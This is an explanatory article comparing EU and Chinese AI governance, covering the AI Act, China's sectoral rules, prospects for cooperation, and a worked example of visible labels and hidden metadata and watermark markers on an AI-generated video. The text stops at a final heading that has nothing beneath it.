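# EU-China cooperation on AI governance: safety testing, labels for AI-generated content, and the limits to agreement

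## How the EU and China regulate AI, and what an agreement could mean

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, tests and official supervision with which governments try to control how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) and what people do with it. The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries with a common market, and China have both written binding rules for AI. Both require companies to mark AI-generated content, and both say that developers must test advanced AI for dangerous failures. Because the same AI products cross their borders, researchers and some officials have asked whether the two could coordinate by sharing what they learn about failures, testing AI in the same way, or even accepting each other's test results. Whether they can depends on how each system works and what each side wants its rules to protect.

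### One European law, graded by risk

The EU regulates AI mainly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act imposes stricter duties on systems that could do more harm, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of photographs to build face recognition databases. The second covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or offers it to users) will have to assess the risks, use good data, log what the system does and make sure that people can oversee it. The third level requires only that people be told when they are talking to a machine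 and that AI-generated content be identifiable. Most AI, from spam filters to video games, falls into the fourth level, for which the Act adds no rules.

Separate rules, in addition to these levels, apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements. If a model is capable or widely used enough that it could cause "systemic" risks, its provider must also assess and reduce them.

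The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the national authorities' work to the Office. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Office alone now oversees most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

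The same amendment changed the timetable, which now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including the transparency rules; the AI Office's powers of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
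| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the EU AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum for failing to mark AI output at €15 million or 3%.

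The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In practice they depend on technical standards, which specify what a phrase like "a high level of accuracy" requires of a company's product. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for writing these standards. The European Commission argued that without them companies would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check. It wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates. The delay matters for cooperation with China because a Chinese test certificate for, say, hiring software might one day satisfy the European rules, but those rules do not apply yet.

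### Separate Chinese rules for separate problems

China has no counterpart to the AI Act. It has general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* treats as the pillars of the system. It supplements these laws with narrower rules, each for one kind of AI. Tom Abram, who studies Chinese foreign policy at the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French think tank, counts five such rules in an interview with the Swedish institute ISDP, *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026).

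The first set, issued in 2021 and in force from 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user of a video or shopping app sees next. The second, issued in 2022 and in force from 2023, covers deepfakes and requires clear labels on synthetic material. The third, issued in 2023 after the arrival of chatbots, applies to generative AI services. It covers algorithms, content and training data, which must be true and accurate, and it introduced a form of licensing. The fourth, from 2025, extended labelling to most AI-generated content, with both a visible notice and information in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the content). The fifth, published in draft in 2025, covers AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It calls for providers to protect minors better and restrict harmful content, and Abram links it to public worry about apps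 such as Xingye, made by the Chinese company MiniMax.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defend China's piece-by-piece approach in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They argue that targeted rules fit better than general ones because industries use AI in very different ways, and that courts, local laws and pilot schemes can supply experience for a national law later. Abram agrees that China often legislates in this order, giving commercial space flight as another example, but he adds a political reason. In his reading, the authorities care first about social stability and the Communist Party's control of information, and less about individual rights as such, so they focus on whichever application looks likely to cause trouble next.

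Several bodies share the work:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, has issued the most important rules and keeps the registry in which many AI services must appear.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology looks after research ethics. Its guidelines of 2023 require certain organisations to set up ethics review committees.
- The Standardization Administration of China leads work on national standards through technical committees. One of them, TC260, covers cybersecurity and writes the detailed specifications for AI labelling and security.
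- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology contributes standards for industry. One of its vice ministers spoke in August 2026 of nearly 200 key AI standards so far, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).
- The State Administration for Market Regulation promotes Chinese proposals in international standards bodies.

A European official who wants to discuss labels, model tests and technical standards would therefore need to talk to at least three Chinese institutions. On the European side, the Commission is involved in all three subjects.

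China may eventually simplify this with a general AI law, but progress has been uneven. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, as the law professor Zhang Linghan noted in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In March 2026 the standing committee of the national legislature promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that in May the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, promised to speed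 up a "foundational, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. For now, an agreement on labels could refer to a specific Chinese text, but an agreement on "high-risk AI" as a whole could not.

### Anquan: safety and security in one word

Chinese ordinarily uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. German *Sicherheit* has the same double meaning. The difficulty with *anquan* is that official Chinese doctrine counts political security, meaning the stability of the state and of Communist Party rule, as the foundation of national security. A Chinese text on "AI *anquan*" can therefore cover a model that helps someone build a weapon, a leak of personal data, and a chatbot that spreads criticism of the Party.

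In November, Wang said that no company or country could solve the problem of AI *anquan* alone, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Wang called on countries to research standards for *anquan* governance together and to coordinate vulnerability reports and risk warnings. European and Chinese engineers would read a vulnerability report the same way, because it describes a software flaw that an attacker could use. The phrase "standards for *anquan* governance" is much less definite. A European who translates it as "safety standards" may think of accidents and misuse, while a Chinese official may think of those and also of the control of political content.

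The ambiguity of "safety" need not prevent an agreement, but it affects how one should be worded. If the two sides promised to test models for "safety", they could sign the same sentence and test for different things. They would know what they had agreed on if the text named specific failures, such as a model giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Wording cannot resolve every difference, however. A chatbot's frank account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would count as a failure under Chinese content rules but not under European ones.

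### The case for cooperation, and its limits

Abram thinks AI governance should become an area in which Europe works with China, as climate policy has long been. He takes cooperation as settled and asks "where and how". He argues mainly that many of the risks cross borders, including cyberattacks that use AI, misinformation, and other threats to citizens and national security. He also thinks the EU could learn from China, which moved early on deepfakes and labels and has experience with registering algorithms. In the foreword to the interview, Maud Descamps describes possible convergence on "technical safety and content labelling" and deeper differences over state authority, individual rights and technological sovereignty, which is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to choose, build and control the technology it depends on.

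Abram acknowledges several obstacles to an agreement. Many Europeans see China's use of AI for surveillance as a warning. Governments treat AI as an economic race, and some European officials and experts suspect that both China and the United States would use global rules to hold the EU back. Europeans also disagree about how much to regulate, and Abram cites French president Emmanuel Macron's complaint that Europe regulates too much and invests too little. For Abram, the most basic obstacle is that European law mainly protects citizens from abuses by the state, whereas Chinese law equips the state to protect the social and political order.

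His optimism rests partly on his own experience of dialogues between experts, where he reports finding real room for convergence. That is useful testimony, but agreement among experts does not bind regulators. Misinformation also fits poorly with the other items on his list because, although it crosses borders, the two governments would dispute what counts as misinformation. Cyberattacks and dangerous technical failures are stronger grounds for cooperation, because each side can describe the harm without first agreeing on politics.

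The wider relationship between the EU and China also limits agreement. In *More partner and less rival*, Yang traces the EU's official description of China to a 2019 Commission paper, which called the country at once a partner for cooperation, an economic competitor and a systemic rival. China rejects this description and says the two are "naturally partners rather than rivals".

### Six levels of agreement

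"Agreement" can mean at least six things, which require very different amounts of trust and law. A talking doll that a Guangdong factory sells in Europe illustrates the differences.

*Exchanging information* is the least demanding option. For example, if European inspectors found that the doll's battery overheats, they would tell their Chinese colleagues. Each side has to believe that the other reports honestly and will not misuse what it learns, but neither needs a new law, except perhaps one that lets it share a company's confidential data. The EU and China already exchange information in other fields. Yang describes a forum on carbon markets that the EU and China launched with Brazil in May 2026, in which governments discuss their carbon pricing while keeping their own approaches.

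With a *common test method*, laboratories on both sides agree how to heat the battery, for how long, and what to measure. Each government can still set its own limit and run its own tests. This requires little trust in the other side, since anyone can repeat the procedure, and neither government has to change its law.

*Technical compatibility* means that the rules differ but one product can meet both. For example, a factory can build a doll to the stricter limit wherever the limits differ and print both the European CE mark and China's CCC mark on the box. This takes almost no trust, because each side checks only whether the product meets its own rules. It can happen without negotiation, as long as neither law forbids what the other requires.

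A *shared standard* goes further because both sides adopt one specification for the doll. Each must accept a text it did not write alone and fit it into its own system, though each still enforces it at home. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China and several other countries have drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, as a proposal for an international standard. The proposal becomes a shared standard in this sense only if the EU adopts it too.

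Under *mutual recognition*, each side accepts the other's certificates, so a doll certified by a laboratory in Guangdong would not be tested again in Rotterdam. European authorities would have to trust the laboratory, the body that accredits it and the officials responsible for punishing false certification. They would also need a formal agreement, and often a change in the law, because they would be giving up a check of their own. Despite these difficulties, the EU and China accept many of each other's safety certificates for civil aircraft and their parts, under an agreement in force since 2020.

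*Joint binding rules* are a treaty that obliges both sides to ban or require the same thing, for example to keep lead out of a doll's paint. Each side must change its own law where it falls short and accept that the other may hold it to the promise. The EU and China both belong to the Minamata Convention on mercury, which works this way for products such as batteries and thermometers.

The upper levels are harder to reach for AI than for dolls. A doll does not change after a laboratory tests it, but a company may update its AI model every few weeks, so a certificate would need rules on when it lapses. A thorough test may also require access to a model's inner workings, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments increasingly treat as strategic assets. The EU is also still building its capacity to evaluate AI models independently, which the Commission expects to be working by 2027.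 Until then, the EU has little of its own to offer in exchange for Chinese test results and little ability to check them.

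## One AI-generated video under Chinese and European labelling rules

Suppose an advertising agency makes a one-minute video in which a transport minister explains new motorway tolls. The minister agreed to the video but was not filmed for it. The agency typed a script into a commercial video generator, which produced her face, her voice and the office behind her. The video looks real and measures 1920 by 1080 pixels (full HD). The agency wants to upload it to a large video platform.

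If the agency works in Hangzhou, the video normally arrives from the generator with a visible label, which is a notice people can see or hear that says the content was made with AI. The platform then adds another notice beside the player. If the agency works in Hamburg, the video may arrive without a visible label. The agency must add one itself, and the AI Act does not require the platform to check whether it did.

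### China: the label arrives with the file

Two Chinese texts apply, both in force since 1 September 2025. The Labelling Measures, which the CAC issued in March 2025 with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator, set out who must label what. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gives the Measures in Chinese and English. The details are in a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates. Companies must follow Chinese standards marked GB, unlike those marked GB/T, which are recommendations.

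Article 4 of the Measures requires visible labels from services whose output could confuse or mislead the public. An appendix to the standard lists typical examples, including chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping, music generators and services that turn text into images or video. The agency's generator is one of these, so its provider must label the video as follows:

- *Words:* The label must be text. It must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), together with the word for "generated" (生成), the word for "synthesised" (合成), or both. The shortest version is AI生成.
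- *Position:* The label must appear in the opening frame, at the edge or in a corner of the picture. The provider may repeat it in the middle and at the end.
- *Size:* The text must be at least 5% as high as the shortest side of the picture. The shortest side here is 1080 pixels, so the minimum is 54 pixels.
- *Duration:* At normal playback speed, the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

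At the minimum size, AI生成 takes up less than a tenth of the picture's width. A viewer would see it for two of the video's sixty seconds, and someone who saw only a clip from the middle would miss it. Article 4 partly makes up for this with a notice around the player. The Chinese text specifies a label in the opening frame *and* around the player, although the English translation has "or".

If the provider offers a download button, the downloaded file must contain the visible label too. The provider must also put a hidden, machine-readable marker in the file's metadata.

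The agency may want a copy of the video without the generator's label, perhaps because it plans to add its own in a matching typeface. Article 9 allows it to request one. The provider may supply this copy if the user agreement makes clear that the agency is now responsible for labelling. The provider must also keep logs, including information about who received the video, for at least six months. The CAC presented this exemption as a response to industry's needs. The agency must still declare that AI made the video and add a visible label before showing it to the public.

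### The Chinese platform checks the upload

Under Article 10 of the Measures, anyone who publishes AI-generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform must provide the tool and remind users to declare. The article also forbids maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels, or offering others the means to do so.

Article 6 requires the platform to look for signs that the video is AI-generated, rather than rely only on the uploader's word, and to display a notice that reflects how strong the evidence is.

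| What the platform finds | Status | Notice beside the video |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden marker in the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated | Confirmed | The video is AI-generated |
| There is no hidden marker, but the uploader declares that AI made the video | Declared | The video may be AI-generated |
| There is neither a marker nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected | The video is suspected to be AI-generated |

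If the minister's video still has its metadata, the platform treats it as confirmed AI-generated content. If the agency's editing software has deleted the metadata but the agency declares that the video is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers only that it "may be" AI-generated, presumably because the platform cannot verify the declaration.

The "suspected" category is the hardest to apply. If the platform misses the traces, a fake circulates without a notice. If it sees traces where there are none, it attaches a notice that casts doubt on a genuine recording, such as one of an official taking a bribe. The Measures contain no procedure for the uploader to contest the notice.

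Involving platforms still makes sense, because people who want to deceive others will not declare their videos and can remove the metadata by filming the screen. The law professor Zhang Linghan said the drafters gave considerable attention to content that should have a label but arrives without one.

### Europe: the agency adds the label

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives separate duties to the company that provides the generator and to the agency that uses it.

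The provider must put a hidden marker in every video and give people a way to detect it, but does not have to add a visible label. Generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that this postponement did not cover deepfake labelling. So in October 2026 the Hamburg agency could lawfully have received a video without a hidden marker from an older generator, but the agency already had to label the video visibly.

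The agency is the "deployer", the EU's term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. A deployer must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) is a video of someone resembling a politician making a speech.

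The video can count as a deepfake even though the agency does not intend to deceive anyone and the minister has consented. The guidelines include a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating staff as an example of a deepfake. A video of an invented minister could also count, because the Commission interprets "existing" to cover people who could plausibly exist. The agency must consider whether likely viewers, who may include children and the elderly, could believe the video is real.

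The agency cannot rely on the hidden marker to inform viewers, because they must be able to notice the disclosure without any special tool. The disclosure must be "clear and distinguishable" no later than when someone first sees the video. Article 50 does not prescribe its wording, size or duration.

For those, the agency can turn to the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, which addresses providers in Section 1 and deployers in Section 2. Under Section 2, the main element of a visible label is "AI" in capital letters, or the abbreviation in the national language where the law rules out English. The deployer should place the label where nothing covers it, for example in the top right corner, and keep it visible long enough for people to notice. The Code sets no minimum size in pixels or duration in seconds.

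Instead, the Code puts more emphasis on repeating the label, which should appear at the start of a video, after every interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage deployers to show it throughout the deepfake, so that it reaches people who join a live broadcast late and appears in screenshots and short clips. For a one-minute video, the simplest solution is to leave the label on throughout.

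The agency can also use a free EU icon, which comes in three versions. One adds "GENERATED" to "AI", another adds "MODIFIED", and a basic version leaves room for further information. In tests with users in several member states, all the designs did well, but those with an added word were significantly easier to notice and understand. The minister's video needs "GENERATED". If the agency had filmed her and used AI only to make her speak Polish, "MODIFIED" would fit.

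Neither the icon nor the Code is compulsory. The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026. On 8 July it concluded that the Code adequately covers the relevant duties, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The AI Board, where the member states sit, endorsed that assessment the next day. Companies that sign the Code can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, and the authorities will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and should expect more questions.

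The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July, do not bind anyone either. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. A European inspector therefore has to argue that a label was not clear, while a Chinese inspector can point to a compulsory minimum of 54 pixels.

The Hamburg agency may add its label with a tool that the platform offers at upload, much as the Hangzhou agency does. But under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's videos is not a deployer, so it does not have to look for missing labels. The Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve labels and help people detect AI content, but does not require this.

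The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, also requires the largest platforms to reduce the "systemic risks" that their services create. It lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one possible measure, and this covers fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software. These platforms therefore have some choice in how they reduce the risk, whereas Chinese platforms must perform the checks that Article 6 prescribes.

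### A cartoon, a news article and a private message

Both systems require a visible label on the agency's video, but small changes to the example can produce different results.

| Case | Visible label in China? | Visible label in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency uploads an obvious cartoon of the minister | Yes, on the standard's list of services | No |
| A comedy programme puts the realistic minister in an obvious satire | Yes, unless special media rules apply | Yes, but in a less intrusive form |
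| A newspaper publishes an AI-written article that an editor has checked | Yes, unless special media rules apply | No |
| A private person sends the realistic video to a friend | Usually, because the file already contains one | No |
| A private person posts the realistic video publicly | Yes | No |
| A company shows the video at a trade fair, having made it with its own in-house generator | Apparently not | Yes |

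China and the EU treat the *cartoon* differently because China classifies the service and the EU looks at the individual video. The Chinese standard lists text-to-video services as a typical source of confusion, whatever kind of video they produce. A provider could argue that nobody would mistake a cartoon for a recording, but it would then have to judge millions of videos one by one, so labelling everything is easier. In the EU, a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a recording is not a deepfake. The Commission's examples are a cartoon version of a historical picture and a video of mice arguing about cheese. Such a cartoon still needs a hidden marker.

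If the satire uses the minister's realistic face, it still counts as a deepfake in the EU, but the programme may disclose this in a way that does not spoil the work. The Code suggests, for example, putting the notice in the credits or beside the player, and a cinema could print it on the ticket. The work must be *evidently* artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, and the Commission interprets this strictly. If a video both informs and entertains, the ordinary rules apply. The Labelling Measures have no such exception, but the CAC notes that separate state rules on news publishing, film production and art take precedence where they set their own labelling requirements.

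A news article about the tolls falls under a different part of Article 50, which requires a deployer to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. The deployer can leave out the label if somebody has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. A newspaper loses the exception if it lets an AI system rewrite a paragraph after the editor has approved the article.

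This exception is based on the idea that readers can hold someone responsible for the article, whatever software produced the first draft. However, readers may never learn about the software. The Chinese rules require disclosure even when an editor has approved the text. The writing service must add a notice to the text or beside it, such as a small raised "AI", and the newspaper must declare that the text is AI-generated when it publishes it online.

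Whether a video sent in a *private message* needs a label depends on who sends it. Article 10 of the Chinese Measures applies to people who "publish" content through an online service. The Measures do not define "publish", but a message to one friend probably does not count. The friend will still usually see a label, because the generator put it in the file. In the EU, a person who makes the video purely for private purposes is not a deployer and has no labelling duty. This exemption does not cover professionals. If the agency makes a deepfake only for its client's employees, it must still inform them, though a notice on the page that hosts the video is enough. An article sent to a small closed group needs no label, because it is not "published".

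The European exemption for private individuals also covers public posts. The Commission's list of exempt activities expressly includes deepfakes that individuals share on social media in their personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money this way, such as an influencer, loses the exemption. But a private citizen could post a convincing fake of the minister on the eve of an election without having to label it under the AI Act. Any check on the video would have to come from the hidden marker, the platform's own policies and other laws, such as those on defamation. In China, the same citizen would have to declare the video, and the platform would have to look for traces of AI if the citizen did not.

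The European rules are stricter at the trade fair. The company is a deployer under those rules whether it shows its deepfake online or offline. The Chinese duties fall on services that the public can use and on people who publish online, so they do not seem to cover a company that builds a generator for itself and shows the result in an exhibition hall.

### What the labels are for, and who pays if they are missing

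China and the EU both want to prevent deception. The CAC introduced the Measures as a way to help people recognise false information, which AI had made much easier to produce. Geopolitechs describes some of the cases that had alarmed the Chinese public. During a national holiday in 2024, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. In them, the voice complained about traffic and used vulgar insults. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, many people shared a picture of a child trapped under rubble, and the picture turned out to be AI-generated. The Commission similarly justifies Article 50 as a response to impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation.

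The CAC also wants labels to show who generated something and where it came from, as well as whether AI was involved. Article 12 requires providers to share labelling information to help combat crime, and the logs under Article 9 record who received an unlabelled copy. This information could help police find a fraudster who used a cloned voice to obtain money or, equally, someone who made fun of an official. The Measures do not restrict the logs to serious crimes.

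The Commission puts more emphasis on enabling viewers to make informed decisions, and it names privacy and freedom of expression among the values that Article 50 should protect. Bontcheva and colleagues add that the visible label concerns only the content's origin, not whether people should trust it. Their Code allows providers to log output under privacy safeguards, but it expressly creates no general commitment to record prompts or user activity.

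These aims help to explain who is responsible for a missing label. In Hamburg, only the agency is liable under the AI Act if the minister's video appears without one, because a client that only ordered the video and left the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer. In Hangzhou, the provider may be liable for not adding a label, the agency for not declaring the video, and the platform for not checking it. App stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content and verify its labelling documents. The Chinese system creates more chances to catch a missing label, but it requires more companies to examine what people publish.

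The EU's maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover applies to deployers as well as providers. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is lower. An agency with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000. A national authority would normally handle its case, and anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain.

The Chinese Measures do not specify penalty amounts. Article 13 leaves punishment to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities under other laws, so the Hangzhou agency cannot work out its maximum penalty from the Measures alone. A case from March 2025, before the labelling duties took effect, shows how those other laws can apply to AI content. A man named Xu used an app's AI function to invent a story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune, and spread it online. The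 police held him for eight days in administrative detention, which does not require a trial. They punished him for a rumour that disrupted public order, so labelling the story as AI-generated might not have prevented the punishment. In the EU, too, a label does not make a defamatory or otherwise illegal deepfake lawful.

### Which rules could match

The video may well have to meet both sets of rules. If the Hangzhou agency posts its deepfake on the open internet and foresees that people in the EU will watch it, Article 50 also applies to the agency.

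It could satisfy both sides with one label that shows "AI" in large capitals in the top right corner, with 生成 beneath it at least 54 pixels high, from the first frame to the last. This label has the words, size, position and duration that the Chinese standard requires, and it follows the European Code on the main element and on repetition. The rules for the label's appearance are therefore already technically compatible. The EU icon alone would not be enough in China, because it has the English word "GENERATED" where the standard requires a Chinese one.

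A shared standard for how labels look would not need much more. China could accept the EU icon as an alternative to the prescribed words, but it would have to amend a compulsory standard. The EU could add a Chinese version without changing the AI Act, through the task force that the Code sets up to develop the icon.

A minimum label size like China's would also help European companies and inspectors, who now decide case by case what is "clear". Repeated labels like Europe's would help Chinese viewers, because a two-second notice is lost when someone cuts a clip that leaves it out. The two sides could test both changes together by showing the same videos to people in both places and counting how many notice the label. They could start from the method and results of the Commission's icon tests, which it has promised to publish.

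Audio labels may be even easier to align. The Chinese standard accepts either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". For now, the European Code requires a brief spoken disclaimer, or another sound if the company explains its meaning to the public. The Code's task force is to develop a common EU signal. The EU has not yet chosen one, so it could consider the Chinese rhythm, which works in any language.

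Agreeing on who must label would be much harder. If the EU required every private person to declare AI content, it would extend the AI Act to personal speech that the law deliberately leaves alone. Requiring platforms to check every upload for traces of AI could conflict with the Digital Services Act, which forbids a general obligation to monitor what users post. If China adopted the European exception for edited news, publishers would decide when readers need not know about the use of AI, a decision that Chinese rules now reserve for the state. If China dropped the logs for unlabelled copies, it would lose part of the tracing that the CAC considers a purpose of the system.

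The EU and China could agree on what a label looks like without changing these rules. A European who moved to Shanghai would then recognise the notice on the minister's video, but might wrongly assume that a private person's video without a notice had been posted under European rules.

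## Hidden markers: can one file satisfy both China and the EU?

Viewers of the minister's video see only the visible label, but the file can also contain hidden markers. China requires one in the metadata. The AI Act requires a machine-readable marking without prescribing its form. Section 1 of the European Code of Practice commits providers that sign it to using both digitally signed metadata and a watermark embedded in the picture and sound.

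A generator can put all of these into one file. The problems start later, when a Chinese platform writes its own number into the file or when somebody wants to find out who made the video.

### China: seven entries in one line of text

Article 5 of the Labelling Measures, in the English text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires the marker to give the content's status, the provider's name or code, and a number for that piece of content. The national standard sets the format. Its Chinese original, *GB45438—2025* (2025), requires a metadata field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name. With invented names and numbers, the video might leave the Hangzhou generator with this line:

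```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"HZVIDEO","ProduceID":"HV-0417","ReservedCode1":"5c1e70ab","ContentPropagator":"HZVIDEO","PropagateID":"HV-0417","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

| Entry | What it records | Value once a platform has published the video |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 = AI-generated, 2 = may be, 3 = suspected | 1 |
| ContentProducer | The generator's provider | HZVIDEO |
| ProduceID | The provider's number for this video | HV-0417 |
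| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the provider | 5c1e70ab |
| ContentPropagator | The platform that distributes the video | PLATFORM-B |
| PropagateID | The platform's number for this video | PB-88301 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | d20f93e6 |

The provider initially fills in the entries reserved for the platform with its own name and number. According to the translation by Geopolitechs, a file may keep only one such marker, so the platform overwrites those entries instead of adding a second marker. If the video later moves to another platform, that platform would presumably overwrite them again. The field therefore shows where the video came from and who distributed it last, but not any distributors in between.

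The three Label values match the three notices that platforms display beside a video. The platform must write the status into the file even when it only suspects AI. If it wrongly suspects a genuine recording, the value for suspected AI, "3", stays in the metadata of every downloaded copy, and the Measures do not explain how the next platform should treat that value.

The reserved codes can protect the line against tampering. The standard's example is a 40-character code made with a hash algorithm. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. An ordinary hash is weak protection because anyone who edits the line can calculate a new one. A digital signature is stronger because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

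In August 2025 TC260, the committee behind the standard, published a security guide that explains how to use signatures. It was one of six practice guides, and the others cover text, image, audio and video files and the detection of AI content, as reported in MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). The security guide combines signatures with hashes that tie the marker to one file, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025). Some of the security data can be open to public checking, but not all of it.

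The guides on file formats specify where the line goes. In JPEG, PNG and GIF images, it goes into XMP, an international metadata format that common photo software already reads, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). For MP4, MOV and four other video formats, providers use the format's own metadata structure, and they use XMP for unlisted formats. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025) notes that the examples use ffmpeg and ExifTool, two free programs. A European fact-checker could read the Chinese marker with the same programs.

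China encourages watermarks inside the content but does not require them, so the only compulsory hidden marker is a line of readable text in the metadata.

### The European Code: a signature and a watermark

The AI Act requires markings that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues recognise in the Code that in most cases no single technique achieves all four. Companies that sign the Code therefore use two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs.

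The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The provider digitally signs and timestamps this information. The watermark has to survive ordinary changes to a file, such as compression, cropping, mirroring or a change of format, as well as someone filming the screen with a phone. Providers must also test it against deliberate attempts to remove or copy it. They may replace the two layers with another technique if they can prove it works at least as well.

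Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code requires one for text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 150 English words. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes a well-known method. Before the model generates each token, a secret rule divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes green ones slightly more likely. A detector with access to the rule counts the green tokens.

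Detection is more reliable in longer texts. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A human text of 200 tokens would then contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. Chance would produce 130 or more in only about one in tens of thousands of such texts. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the same share would be 13 green ones, and chance produces at least that many about one time in eight.

Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark because it replaces tokens. Souverain compared the main families of text watermark with the AI Act's four criteria and found none that met all four. The Code allows for this by letting providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, who can interpret an uncertain result.

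For other content, a provider must offer a free detector to everyone who might see it. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if their detector is expensive to run, but they may not charge authorities, the media, researchers or civil society groups. The result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that a fact-checker now has to upload a suspicious video to one company's detector after another. The Code requires its signatories to fix this by 2 February 2027. They can use a common access method that sends a query to the right detector, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or choose another solution that works comparably well.

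A Chinese generator sold in Europe could join any of these. The ContentProducer field in China's marker is already something like a signpost, because it names the provider. It is lost with the rest of the metadata, whereas a signpost in the watermark could survive.

### How a Content Credential works

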